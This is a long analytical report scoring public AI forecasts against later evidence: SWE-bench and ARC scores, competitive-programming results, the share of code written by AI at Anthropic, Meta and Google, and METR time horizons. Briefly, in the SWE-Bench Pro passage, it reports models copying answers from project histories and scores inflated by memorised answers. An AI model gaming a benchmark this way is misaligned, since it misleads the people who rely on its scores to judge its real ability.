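Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though. *SWE-bench* also gives results for related tests on which Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 by even more. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% to Opus 4.6's 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with larger changes to the code, and 59.0% to 27.1% on a version with screenshots. Remembering answers to SWE-bench Verified would not have helped much with either test.

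SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, has since had the same trouble. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. OpenAI then audited that test too, found about 30% of the problems flawed, and withdrew its recommendation, The Decoder reported. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying the answers from the projects' histories.

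OpenAI had something to gain by discrediting SWE-bench Verified, because models from its competitor Anthropic were doing very well on it. But OpenAI had created that version of SWE-bench itself, and it published evidence against its own model. Epoch AI, which once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Amodei's prediction still counts as met late, because he named a score and a date. But he also described SWE-bench as a set of "professional real-world software engineering tasks", and the audit makes it unclear when, or whether, models could do 90% of those tasks without relying on memory.

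### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet's forecast is harder to score because he doubted a result rather than predicting one. In a June 2024 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*), he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than $1 million for solving ARC.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rules use ideas a four-year-old has, such as objects, counting and basic physics. Chollet tried to make every puzzle different from the others and from anything online, so that a model could not answer from memory. He said average people had scored about 85%. The best AI entry at the time, by Jack Cole, had scored about 35%.

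Patel asked whether large language models (LLMs) would be on track for AGI if the biggest model scored 80% within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would do it, but added, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." When Patel asked again later, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes."

That answer applied only if the model's training did not try to anticipate the test. Chollet considered it cheating for a company to generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until some happened to match the hidden ones. He also gave no weight to high scores on school mathematics tests, which he thought a model could pass by memorizing a limited set of solution patterns. He allowed a model to write and run code, and to train on some ARC-like puzzles, but not tens of millions. More generally, he wanted to see many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to something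 truly new.

The result came on 20 December 2024, six months after the interview, and Chollet (2024) reported it himself in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The higher score was above the 80% that Patel had named.

The December result should count because Patel had asked what the biggest model could do, rather than what customers could buy. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was cheaper to run and scored well below 80%, so arguably no product had passed the threshold by June 2025.

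### Was o3 the kind of system he had ruled out?

Chollet's doubts were about LLMs, so the verdict depends on whether o3 was an LLM. In the interview, he described an LLM as a very large memory that retrieves stored patterns and recombines them slightly. Its internal settings are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from the puzzle in front of it. He said Cole's system overcame this by retraining itself briefly on each puzzle, and would have scored only 1% or 2% without this step.

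He expected the winning system to combine program search with deep learning, the method behind LLMs. In program search, a computer tries many small programs until one produces the right grids. This requires very few examples, but there are too many possible programs to try them all, so deep learning would suggest the most promising ones.

After the December result, Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He did not think it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a deep-learning model. If so, it was close to the hybrid he had recommended and was not an LLM in the sense he had criticised.

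Researchers at OpenAI described o3 more simply, as a language model that had gone through more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, o1. By that description, the company had further trained the technology Chollet considered a dead end.

The critics also have the stronger case in a related argument from the original interview. Patel said some of his friends, who expected AGI within a couple of years, agreed that making LLMs bigger would not be enough. They thought it would be fairly easy to add what was missing by letting the model reason step by step and rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, and they expected this to happen within the next couple of years. Chollet replied that this kind of deliberate reasoning was "the hard part". Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in much the way Patel's friends described.

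Chollet was right that a model answering only from fixed memory would do badly at ARC, but he greatly overestimated how hard it would be to turn an LLM into something better. His remark most naturally means that he did not expect the LLM companies to reach 80% within a year, and one of them did. His forecast was therefore wrong, though he had hedged it and gave no probability.

Some critics also objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. That is far fewer than the tens of millions he had described as cheating, so the result seems to meet the condition he set in June. He said then that such a result would quite possibly put AI on track for AGI, and he later shortened his own AGI timeline.

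### The later ARC tests

Scores on the original puzzles kept rising, and costs fell. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, at about 52 cents per puzzle.

By then the foundation had introduced two more versions of the test. Chollet had planned the second before o3 existed, which suggests he wasn't just changing the test because AI was about to pass it. He told Patel in June 2024 that the first version had flaws. Some puzzles were too similar to one another, and others might resemble something online. He planned to release the second version "later this year". It came out in March 2025, later than he had forecast.

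ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. The public version of o3 scored about 3% on it in 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 77% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

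*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models because the standard harness gives every company's model the same support. The 37-point gap shows how much a forecast about "a model" can depend on the software around it.

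No guest in these interviews predicted a date for either of the later tests, so the scores on those tests do not show whether any forecast was right. They are relevant to Chollet's broader argument that novelty is a serious obstacle for LLM-based systems. The original ARC puzzles stayed hard for AI systems for five years, while the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 62.7% in six months. If the obstacle were as serious as Chollet believed in 2024, scores on a new kind of test should have risen more slowly.

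Knoop did not expect anyone to win the contest's main prize in 2024, and nobody did. Winning required a score of 85%, and an entry had 12 hours to solve 100 puzzles on a single, rather old graphics chip with no internet access. He also thought that ARC would take "years to solve". o3 passed 85% within six months, but it used far more computing power than the rules allowed. This second forecast was wrong if any AI system counts, but at the end of 2024 it still looked sound for systems that had to obey the contest's limits.

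### Weil and competitive programming

In March 2025, Weil appeared on Overpowered, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Varun Mayya and the YouTuber Tanmay Bhat. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025) reports that he said AI could surpass human coders on competitive-programming benchmarks by the end of the year. In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve difficult puzzles within a time limit. The deadline is clear, but "human coders" could mean typical contestants or the best ones. The second reading is more interesting, because by early 2025 AI was already better than most contestants.

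Two world finals in 2025 tested the prediction. The first was the AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo in July, which invite a small number of the world's best individual programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving their answer to an open-ended problem that has no perfect solution. In the algorithmic division, they must find exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems.

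OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division. The model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to take part in the algorithmic division.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, held its world finals in Azerbaijan that September. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and beat every human team. According to The Neuron's *How OpenAI Beat Every Human Team at the World's Hardest Coding Competition* (2025), an interview with an OpenAI research lead, the system combined GPT-5 with experimental reasoning models. The public could not use the experimental models, but Weil had not said anything about public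 release.

Weil's forecast was met on time if AI only had to beat the world's best student teams. Whether it was met is less certain if AI had to beat the best programmers of any age in every major format, because a person had won the AtCoder heuristic final only two months before the ICPC. OpenAI's models improved quickly between the two events and might have won at AtCoder by December, but there was no second final that year to test this.

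OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic contest at the 2026 AtCoder finals, even though the organisers had chosen a problem they thought would favour people. Psyho guessed that the human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithmic division the next day, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve. On the strictest reading, Weil's forecast was met some months after his deadline.

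Weil had an advantage over most forecasters because he was a senior executive at the company whose systems took part. He probably knew how fast the systems were improving, and his company could decide which contests to enter. His forecast was good, but it is better evidence of his access to information than of unusual skill at prediction.

### What the scores leave out

Claims about benchmarks are easier to check than most podcast remarks because somebody has already chosen the tasks and the marking rules. But automatic marking also makes benchmarks easy to train for with reinforcement learning, so scores can rise faster than a model's ability to do similar work that isn't in a benchmark.

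This does not always happen. Patel told Chollet that the data company Scale had written new questions in the style of a well-known school mathematics test. Some models did much worse on them, including one from the French company Mistral, but the Claude and GPT models did about as well as before, so their earlier scores had reflected a real ability to solve that kind of problem. Programming is harder to check this way, because a good program needs more than correct output.

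METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed all the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and they would have rejected many of the fixes. The study covered only 95 of the 500 problems, so it cannot give a precise figure for the whole benchmark, but a high score overstates how much of the work a project could use as it stands. The tasks were also small. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study.

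Contest results have similar limits. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before joining the coding company Cursor, said in December 2025 in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, had seemed within reach to AI researchers as early as 2022. When a model achieved it, he said, the world did not change much. He explained that reinforcement learning does not carry over well to tasks unlike those in training, and that much of the work in most jobs is messy, unlike Olympiad problems, which are easy to verify.

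Amodei told Fridman that even when AI could do 80% of a programmer's job, people would spend more time on the rest, such as the overall design of a system. He expected this to remain true for perhaps two to four years, and he did not claim that 90% on SWE-bench would make programmers unnecessary.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to pass 90%, fits that expectation. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the engineers who keep the company's services running found the model extremely fast at locating faults. It had often found one by the time an engineer had opened two dashboards. But they still could not let it fix live systems unsupervised, because it frequently mistook correlation for causation and struggled to change course when its first explanation was wrong.

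## Did AI come to write most of the code?

AI came to write most of the code at Anthropic, though probably later than Amodei forecast. Google reports that AI writes most of its code too, and Meta has very likely reached that point. For the software industry as a whole, Amodei's forecast was much too early. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell AI or have spent heavily on it, and the companies count different things. The extra code has produced far less extra software than the raw numbers would lead one to expect.

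### The claims and their deadlines

Mark Zuckerberg made the earliest claim, on the Joe Rogan Experience in January 2025. He said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that "can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*. He expected it to be very expensive to run at first. He added that AI engineers would eventually build a lot of the code in Meta's apps, but he gave no date. When Meta published its results later that month, it was planning an assistant that would match "a good mid-level engineer", according to Fortune (2025).

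In April 2025, Zuckerberg made a narrower claim to Patel. Meta was building agents to write code and do research for its own Llama models, and he guessed that AI would write most of the code for these efforts "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months". The 18 months end in late October 2026. Patel's title for the episode, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, extends the guess to the whole company. Zuckerberg meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". He excluded autocomplete, in which a tool finishes code that a programmer has started.

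Amodei made his claim in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, rather than on a podcast, but it is included here because he defended it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world where AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The deadlines are September 2025 and March 2026. The word "may" makes the second claim much weaker than the first, and he did not specify whose code he meant.

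### Four measures that people confuse

- **Lines written** covers everything an AI produces in the course of the work, including a script that someone runs once and deletes.
- **Merged code** covers only what a company accepts into its shared codebase, where colleagues build on it or customers use it. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which someone reviews before merging it.
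- **Whole tasks** are engineering jobs done from start to finish, including setting up the computers, testing the result and writing the design documents.
- **Demand for engineers** is how many of them employers want.

AI can score very high on the first measure without changing the last. In his February 2026 episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that compilers already "write all the lines of software". Compilers translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, but nobody thinks they replaced programmers.

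Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and review. If AI does 90% of the coding and takes up none of the engineer's time, the same work takes 64% as long, so output rises by about 56%. If AI does all of the coding, output rises by about 67%. Amodei told Patel that going from 90% to 100% of lines makes a big difference to productivity. That would be true only if removing the last tenth also freed the engineer in some other way, such as by letting several agents run unattended.

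Amodei put these measures on a scale that runs from 90% of lines to all lines, then 90% of whole tasks, then all of today's tasks, and finally 90% less demand for engineers. He called the first step "a very weak criterion" and said that people had misunderstood his forecast as one about jobs. The 2025 transcript supports him, because he said then that a programmer would still have to decide what the app should do, make the main design choices, fit the code to other people's work and judge whether the design was secure.

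| Claim and deadline | Lines written | Merged code | Whole tasks | Demand for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI as a mid-level engineer, Dec 2025 | Met on time | Cannot be scored, as he named no share | Probably missed | No claim |
| Zuckerberg: most code for Meta's AI efforts, Oct 2026 | Cannot be scored, but probably met | Cannot be scored, but probably met | Cannot be scored | Expected a rise, with no deadline |
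| Amodei: 90%, Sep 2025, at Anthropic | Met on time, or nearly | Not met on time; over 80% by May 2026 | No claim | No claim |
| Amodei: essentially all, Mar 2026, at Anthropic | Cannot be scored, as staff gave different figures | Missed | No claim | No claim |
| Amodei: both figures, for the whole industry | Missed | Missed | No claim | No claim |

### Was there a mid-level engineer by the end of 2025?

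By the end of 2025, some very good programmers had stopped writing code themselves. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon made a similar claim (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Both worked for companies that sell coding tools, but their accounts are reasonable evidence that an AI could write professional code when an expert told it what to build.

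An engineer's job also includes working out what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, describes three stages in its engineers' progress. New engineers fix a fault that someone else has specified. More experienced engineers are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide which problems deserve attention. A mid-level engineer is roughly at the second stage.

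Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That implies about 26% in November 2025, a month before Zuckerberg's deadline. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the exact figures may be unreliable. These were also the hardest of four kinds of task, and a mid-level engineer spends much of the week on easier ones. But a mid-level engineer who failed at three-quarters of the open-ended problems would need more supervision than is usual at that level. Many Anthropic staff also thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025.

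Zuckerberg's claim is right if "mid-level engineer" means an AI that can write code on request, and probably wrong if it means one that can do an engineer's job. His "effectively" and "sort of" leave room for the first reading. But he named Meta first among the companies that would have such an AI, and the evidence from Meta is unfavorable. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation (Paul, 2026), reports that in the first half of 2026, Meta's internal data suggested its agents were not delivering the productivity gains it had hoped for.

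### Redwood Research's check on the 90% claim

In October 2025, about seven months after making his forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. News articles repeated his claim. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that his claim was not true.

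Redwood Research started from the reading most favourable to Amodei, that he had meant only Anthropic's code. It then checked the full exchange, in which Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic and Amodei replied that this was so "on many teams" but "not uniformly". A month earlier, Amodei had put the share at "70, 80, 90%", mostly below the forecast. An Anthropic employee had also claimed 90% at a conference. Redwood Research weighed these statements against private conversations with other Anthropic staff.

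It next limited the count to code of the kind that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they merge. It left out code that models produce during their own training and material that is really training data. Extra work, such as a web page for viewing an experiment's results, counted if a person might plausibly have done it, even if nobody would have bothered without AI.

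By this standard, AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but only about 50% across the company. If all code that was at all useful counted, including scripts that ran once, the company-wide figure would be closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood Research thought few listeners would have taken Amodei to mean this broader count, because people don't normally include throwaway scripts when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

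The post also estimated how wrong the forecast was. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. A 65% forecast that fails scores 0.42 on the Brier scale, which is worse than a coin flip. Redwood Research's author had expected the forecast to fail, and claimed to have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. Winning one bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other person gave it, so if Amodei gave failure 35%, the author would have given it a little over 70%. But the author reconstructed both sets of probabilities afterwards, so this is a rough measure.

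Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of Amodei's forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after he made it. The main weakness of Redwood's post is that the 50% figure depends partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish an exact figure and explain what it covered, and Anthropic later did both.

### Anthropic's own figures

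By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Amodei's forecast was bold because he expected the share to go from a few percent to 90% in about half a year. If Redwood Research was right, it reached about 50% in seven months, a huge increase but well short of his forecast.

| Date | Share written by AI | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
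|---|---|---|---|
| Before Feb 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Sep 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Not stated | Amodei, self-reported |
| Oct 2025 | About 50% | Merged code | Redwood Research, outside estimate |
| Jan 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code across the company | Anthropic spokesperson, self-reported |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude | Anthropic, self-reported |

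In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast "happened at Anthropic". Anthropic says its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the figure of just over 80% given three months later covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude.

The lower figure probably also understates Claude's share of merged code. Anthropic's tracing system misses some of Claude's work, and ordinary software automatically generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. If Claude wrote 82% of merged lines, people wrote 9% and automatic tools wrote 9%, Claude would have written 90% of the lines that either it or a person wrote. Anthropic has not published this breakdown, so it is unclear whether Claude's share had reached 90% by May.

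The difference in measures therefore explains how Amodei could give a figure of 90% in 2026 while his company published a lower one, but it does much less to justify his original deadline. In autumn 2025, the forecast was roughly right only if throwaway scripts counted, and he had not told his audience that they did. For merged code, the forecast was not met on time, though it may have been met late. He also told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it was closer to eleven, which made the deadline seem more recent than it was.

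The claim that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026 did worse. Cherny said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90%. Even Claude Code, where one would expect the highest share, was only about 90% AI-written. In May, AI wrote over 80% of merged code, which is not "essentially all" even allowing for some undercounting. Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so the miss counts less against him than the first.

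### Google and the rest of the industry

Google has reported a rapid rise in the share of its new code that AI generates. In 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the share was more than a quarter, with engineers overseeing the work. Google later put it at 50%, and then at 75%. These figures are self-reported, and the first probably included a lot of autocomplete, which Zuckerberg excluded from his own forecast. Part of the rise may therefore reflect AI moving from finishing lines that a person had begun to writing whole changes, which would be a bigger advance than the percentages alone suggest.

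Other large software companies reported much less in 2025. Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a figure of about 30% that April, and Salesforce reported something similar, according to Nolan. The best independent estimate came from a study published in *Science* in January 2026. It estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (small self-contained pieces of a program) from the United States on GitHub, a site that stores much of the world's software, and a smaller share of those from other countries. The study covered only one language and had to infer which functions came from AI, and its data must be somewhat older than its publication date. But 29% is so far below 90% that these limitations could not make Amodei's forecast correct for the whole industry.

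The number of commits (saved sets of changes) has surged since then. GitHub received roughly one billion in 2025 and about 275 million a week by mid-2026, around 14 times the 2025 weekly average, according to figures that Anthropic cites. If people were still making commits at the 2025 rate, more than nine in ten would now come from something else, and coding agents are the obvious explanation. This does not mean that AI writes nine-tenths of the world's working software, because commits vary greatly in size and an agent may save its work every few minutes, often in a project that nobody will ever use. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but this counts a project whether agents wrote one line of it or all of it.

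AI may well write most new code across the industry now, at least if throwaway code counts. Nobody has published a good measurement of its share of merged code. In January 2026, Cherny predicted that most of the industry would see figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", but that prediction is too vague to score.

### What happened at Meta

Meta has not published the share of code that AI writes for its model research, so Zuckerberg's April 2025 claim cannot be scored properly. Indirect evidence suggests he was right about the quantity. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a June 2026 post in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, to 320 for every 100 the year before. If Meta's staff were writing no more changes by hand than before, AI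 accounted for at least 220 of every 320, or 69%.

One weakness of this calculation is that it counts changes rather than lines, and agents may split their work into smaller pieces than people do. Another is that it covers more than research on Meta's models, although Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* says the same figure covers the company's AI software platforms and infrastructure, which is closer to what Zuckerberg was talking about. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports from conversations with Meta staff that changes with no human input, checked only by another AI, had become very common across the codebase, which goes well beyond autocomplete.

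Zuckerberg's condition about quality looks much harder to meet. Engadget reports that technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40%, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%. The Pragmatic Engineer blamed one outage partly on code that AI had written and reviewed, and partly on deep cuts to security teams. Meta was making three times as many changes, so more incidents would be expected, and incidents per change fell. But an agent that wrote better code than a very good engineer, and whose work needed no human check, should not have caused so much extra repair work.

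He also told Patel that AI would lead to more demand for people "for at least the foreseeable future". His example was customer support. Meta had never been able to afford phone support for its 3.5 billion users, but if AI handled 90% of the calls, the service might become cheap enough to offer, and Meta would hire more people to take the remaining calls.

Meta, by contrast, has so far cut its workforce. In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up Project OT, a plan for small teams of people to oversee AI workers. Some scenarios cut individual teams by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off a second round planned for November, Paul reports. It also moved another 20% to 30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to preparing training data for AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Meta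 (2026) told investors that it had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier.

These cuts are weak evidence that AI can do the work of the people who left. Meta said the project was partly meant to reduce costs, and its agents were falling short of expectations when it made the cuts. The headcount also covers all staff, not just engineers. Since Zuckerberg set no date for the rise in demand, his claim cannot be scored, but the early evidence from his own company goes against it. Elsewhere, openings for junior software engineers have fallen as AI has written more code, though Nolan notes that nobody has firmly established that one caused the other.

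### Did more code mean more software?

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why, if coding agents were so productive, there was no "renaissance of software", with all the new features that would not otherwise exist. Amodei agreed that obstacles outside the model slow things down, but still expected the effect to be very fast.

Developers are producing more with AI. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. But more pull requests don't necessarily give users anything new. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. The gap may be smaller for most developers, because 180% was the largest effect.

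Meta's internal figures show a similar gap. The Next Web reports that code changes rose 220%, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%. A 36% increase in a year is still good for a large company, but each feature involved more than twice as many changes as before, and AI may not account for all of the 36%.

One explanation is that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so people ask for more of it. This is why Redwood Research guessed that an engineer at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive. A reader of its post objected that good companies review what they merge. If 90% of the merged code came from AI and was as good as before, the reader expected engineers to be at least four times as productive. The objection has some force, since review should keep out bad code, but review does not always remove sound code that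 isn't worth much.

Reviewing code also takes time. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company found that people could not review it all quickly enough. Claude now also reads every proposed change. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

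Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought this was also somewhat too high, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

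However, counting features and releases can miss real benefits. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without AI. A count of new features would have left out these fixes, even though customers would have noticed a more reliable service.

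Amodei made his next coding forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a tougher test than a forecast about lines of code because it covers whole tasks. The deadline is January 2027, so the forecast is still open.

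## Did agents become able to work alone?

Agents became able to do a few hours of well-specified programming alone at about the time two Anthropic researchers predicted. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made the prediction to Patel in May 2025. Agents do much worse on real projects inside companies, and worse still at open-ended work such as running a shop. Most of Douglas and Bricken's predictions about ordinary computer use are either too vague to score or not yet due.

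| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Software agents do a couple of hours of competent, independent work | May 2026 | METR's best 80% horizon was about 3 hours in May 2026 | Met on time, for well-specified tasks |
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Software agents do close to a junior engineer's day | May 2026 | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours; 80% horizon of about 3 | Met on time, on most readings |
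| Schulman, May 2024 | A model could carry out a whole coding project | May 2026 | Whole games and apps from one prompt in December 2025 | Met on time, for small projects |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Three-step Photoshop edit; flight booking "totally solved" | May 2026 | He set no success rate | Cannot be scored |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Clicks through tax software, but not with high trust | May 2026 | He set no success rate | Cannot be scored |
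| Douglas, May 2025 | Reliably handles expense receipts | Dec 2026 | Not yet due | Still open |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Flags its own doubts | Dec 2026 | Flawed work at OpenAI still looked finished | Still open |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Does a person's full taxes, if a lab cares | Dec 2026 | Not yet due | Still open |
| Patel, Jun 2025 | Does his business taxes: 50% by 2028 | Dec 2028 | Not yet due | Still open |
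| Karpathy, Oct 2025 | Agents need about a decade to work | About Oct 2035 | Coding agents won him over in two months | Still open, but wrong for coding agents |

### A junior engineer's day

Douglas told Patel that agents would do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer" at some point between the end of 2025 and May 2026. He also described this as "a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". Bricken agreed but said performance was uneven. He thought an agent could already save someone a whole day on routine website code.

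Douglas seems to have meant the two descriptions to match, since a junior engineer may need a day for something that a good one finishes in two hours. METR's time horizon fits the two-hour figure better because the people METR times are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience.

Douglas did not say how often the agent had to succeed, and whether his prediction came true depends heavily on that. At a 50% success rate, it was nearly true when he made it. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3, released a month before the interview, a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. By August, four months before the start of the period he named, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. But an agent that fails half the time is a poor match for "quite competent".

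The 50% figures soon rose far above a couple of hours. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure one of its researchers discusses in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even a full 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in May. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

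At an 80% success rate, Douglas's prediction of a couple of hours came true much more narrowly, about three weeks before the deadline. GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. The best figure had risen to about an hour and a half by 20 April 2026, and it reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would not change the result.

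The gap between the two success rates comes from the shape of METR's curve. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. The curve is therefore shallow, and an agent has to move to much shorter tasks to become much more reliable. The same formula gives a rough 95% horizon for each model.

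| Success rate | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | At least 16 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95%, by extrapolation | About 4 minutes | Half an hour at most |

METR does not publish 95% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could change them a lot, so the bottom row is only a rough guide. Still, it shows why someone who needs dependable work might trust a model with a 16-hour horizon only with half-hour tasks. Suppose an engineer gives an agent four two-hour jobs in a day. If the agent succeeds at each job 80% of the time and its failures are independent, it gets all four right on 41% of days. At a 50% success rate, it does so on 6% of days.

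Failures are not fully independent, though. METR ran GPT-5 several times on each task that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with that last group. An engineer who learns which jobs an agent always gets right can safely delegate them, which is how Bricken could find agents so useful for websites when their average performance was poor.

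A statistician's criticism of METR's scale does little to weaken Douglas's claim. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked. But nearly all the progress relevant to Douglas's claim was on tasks longer than 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

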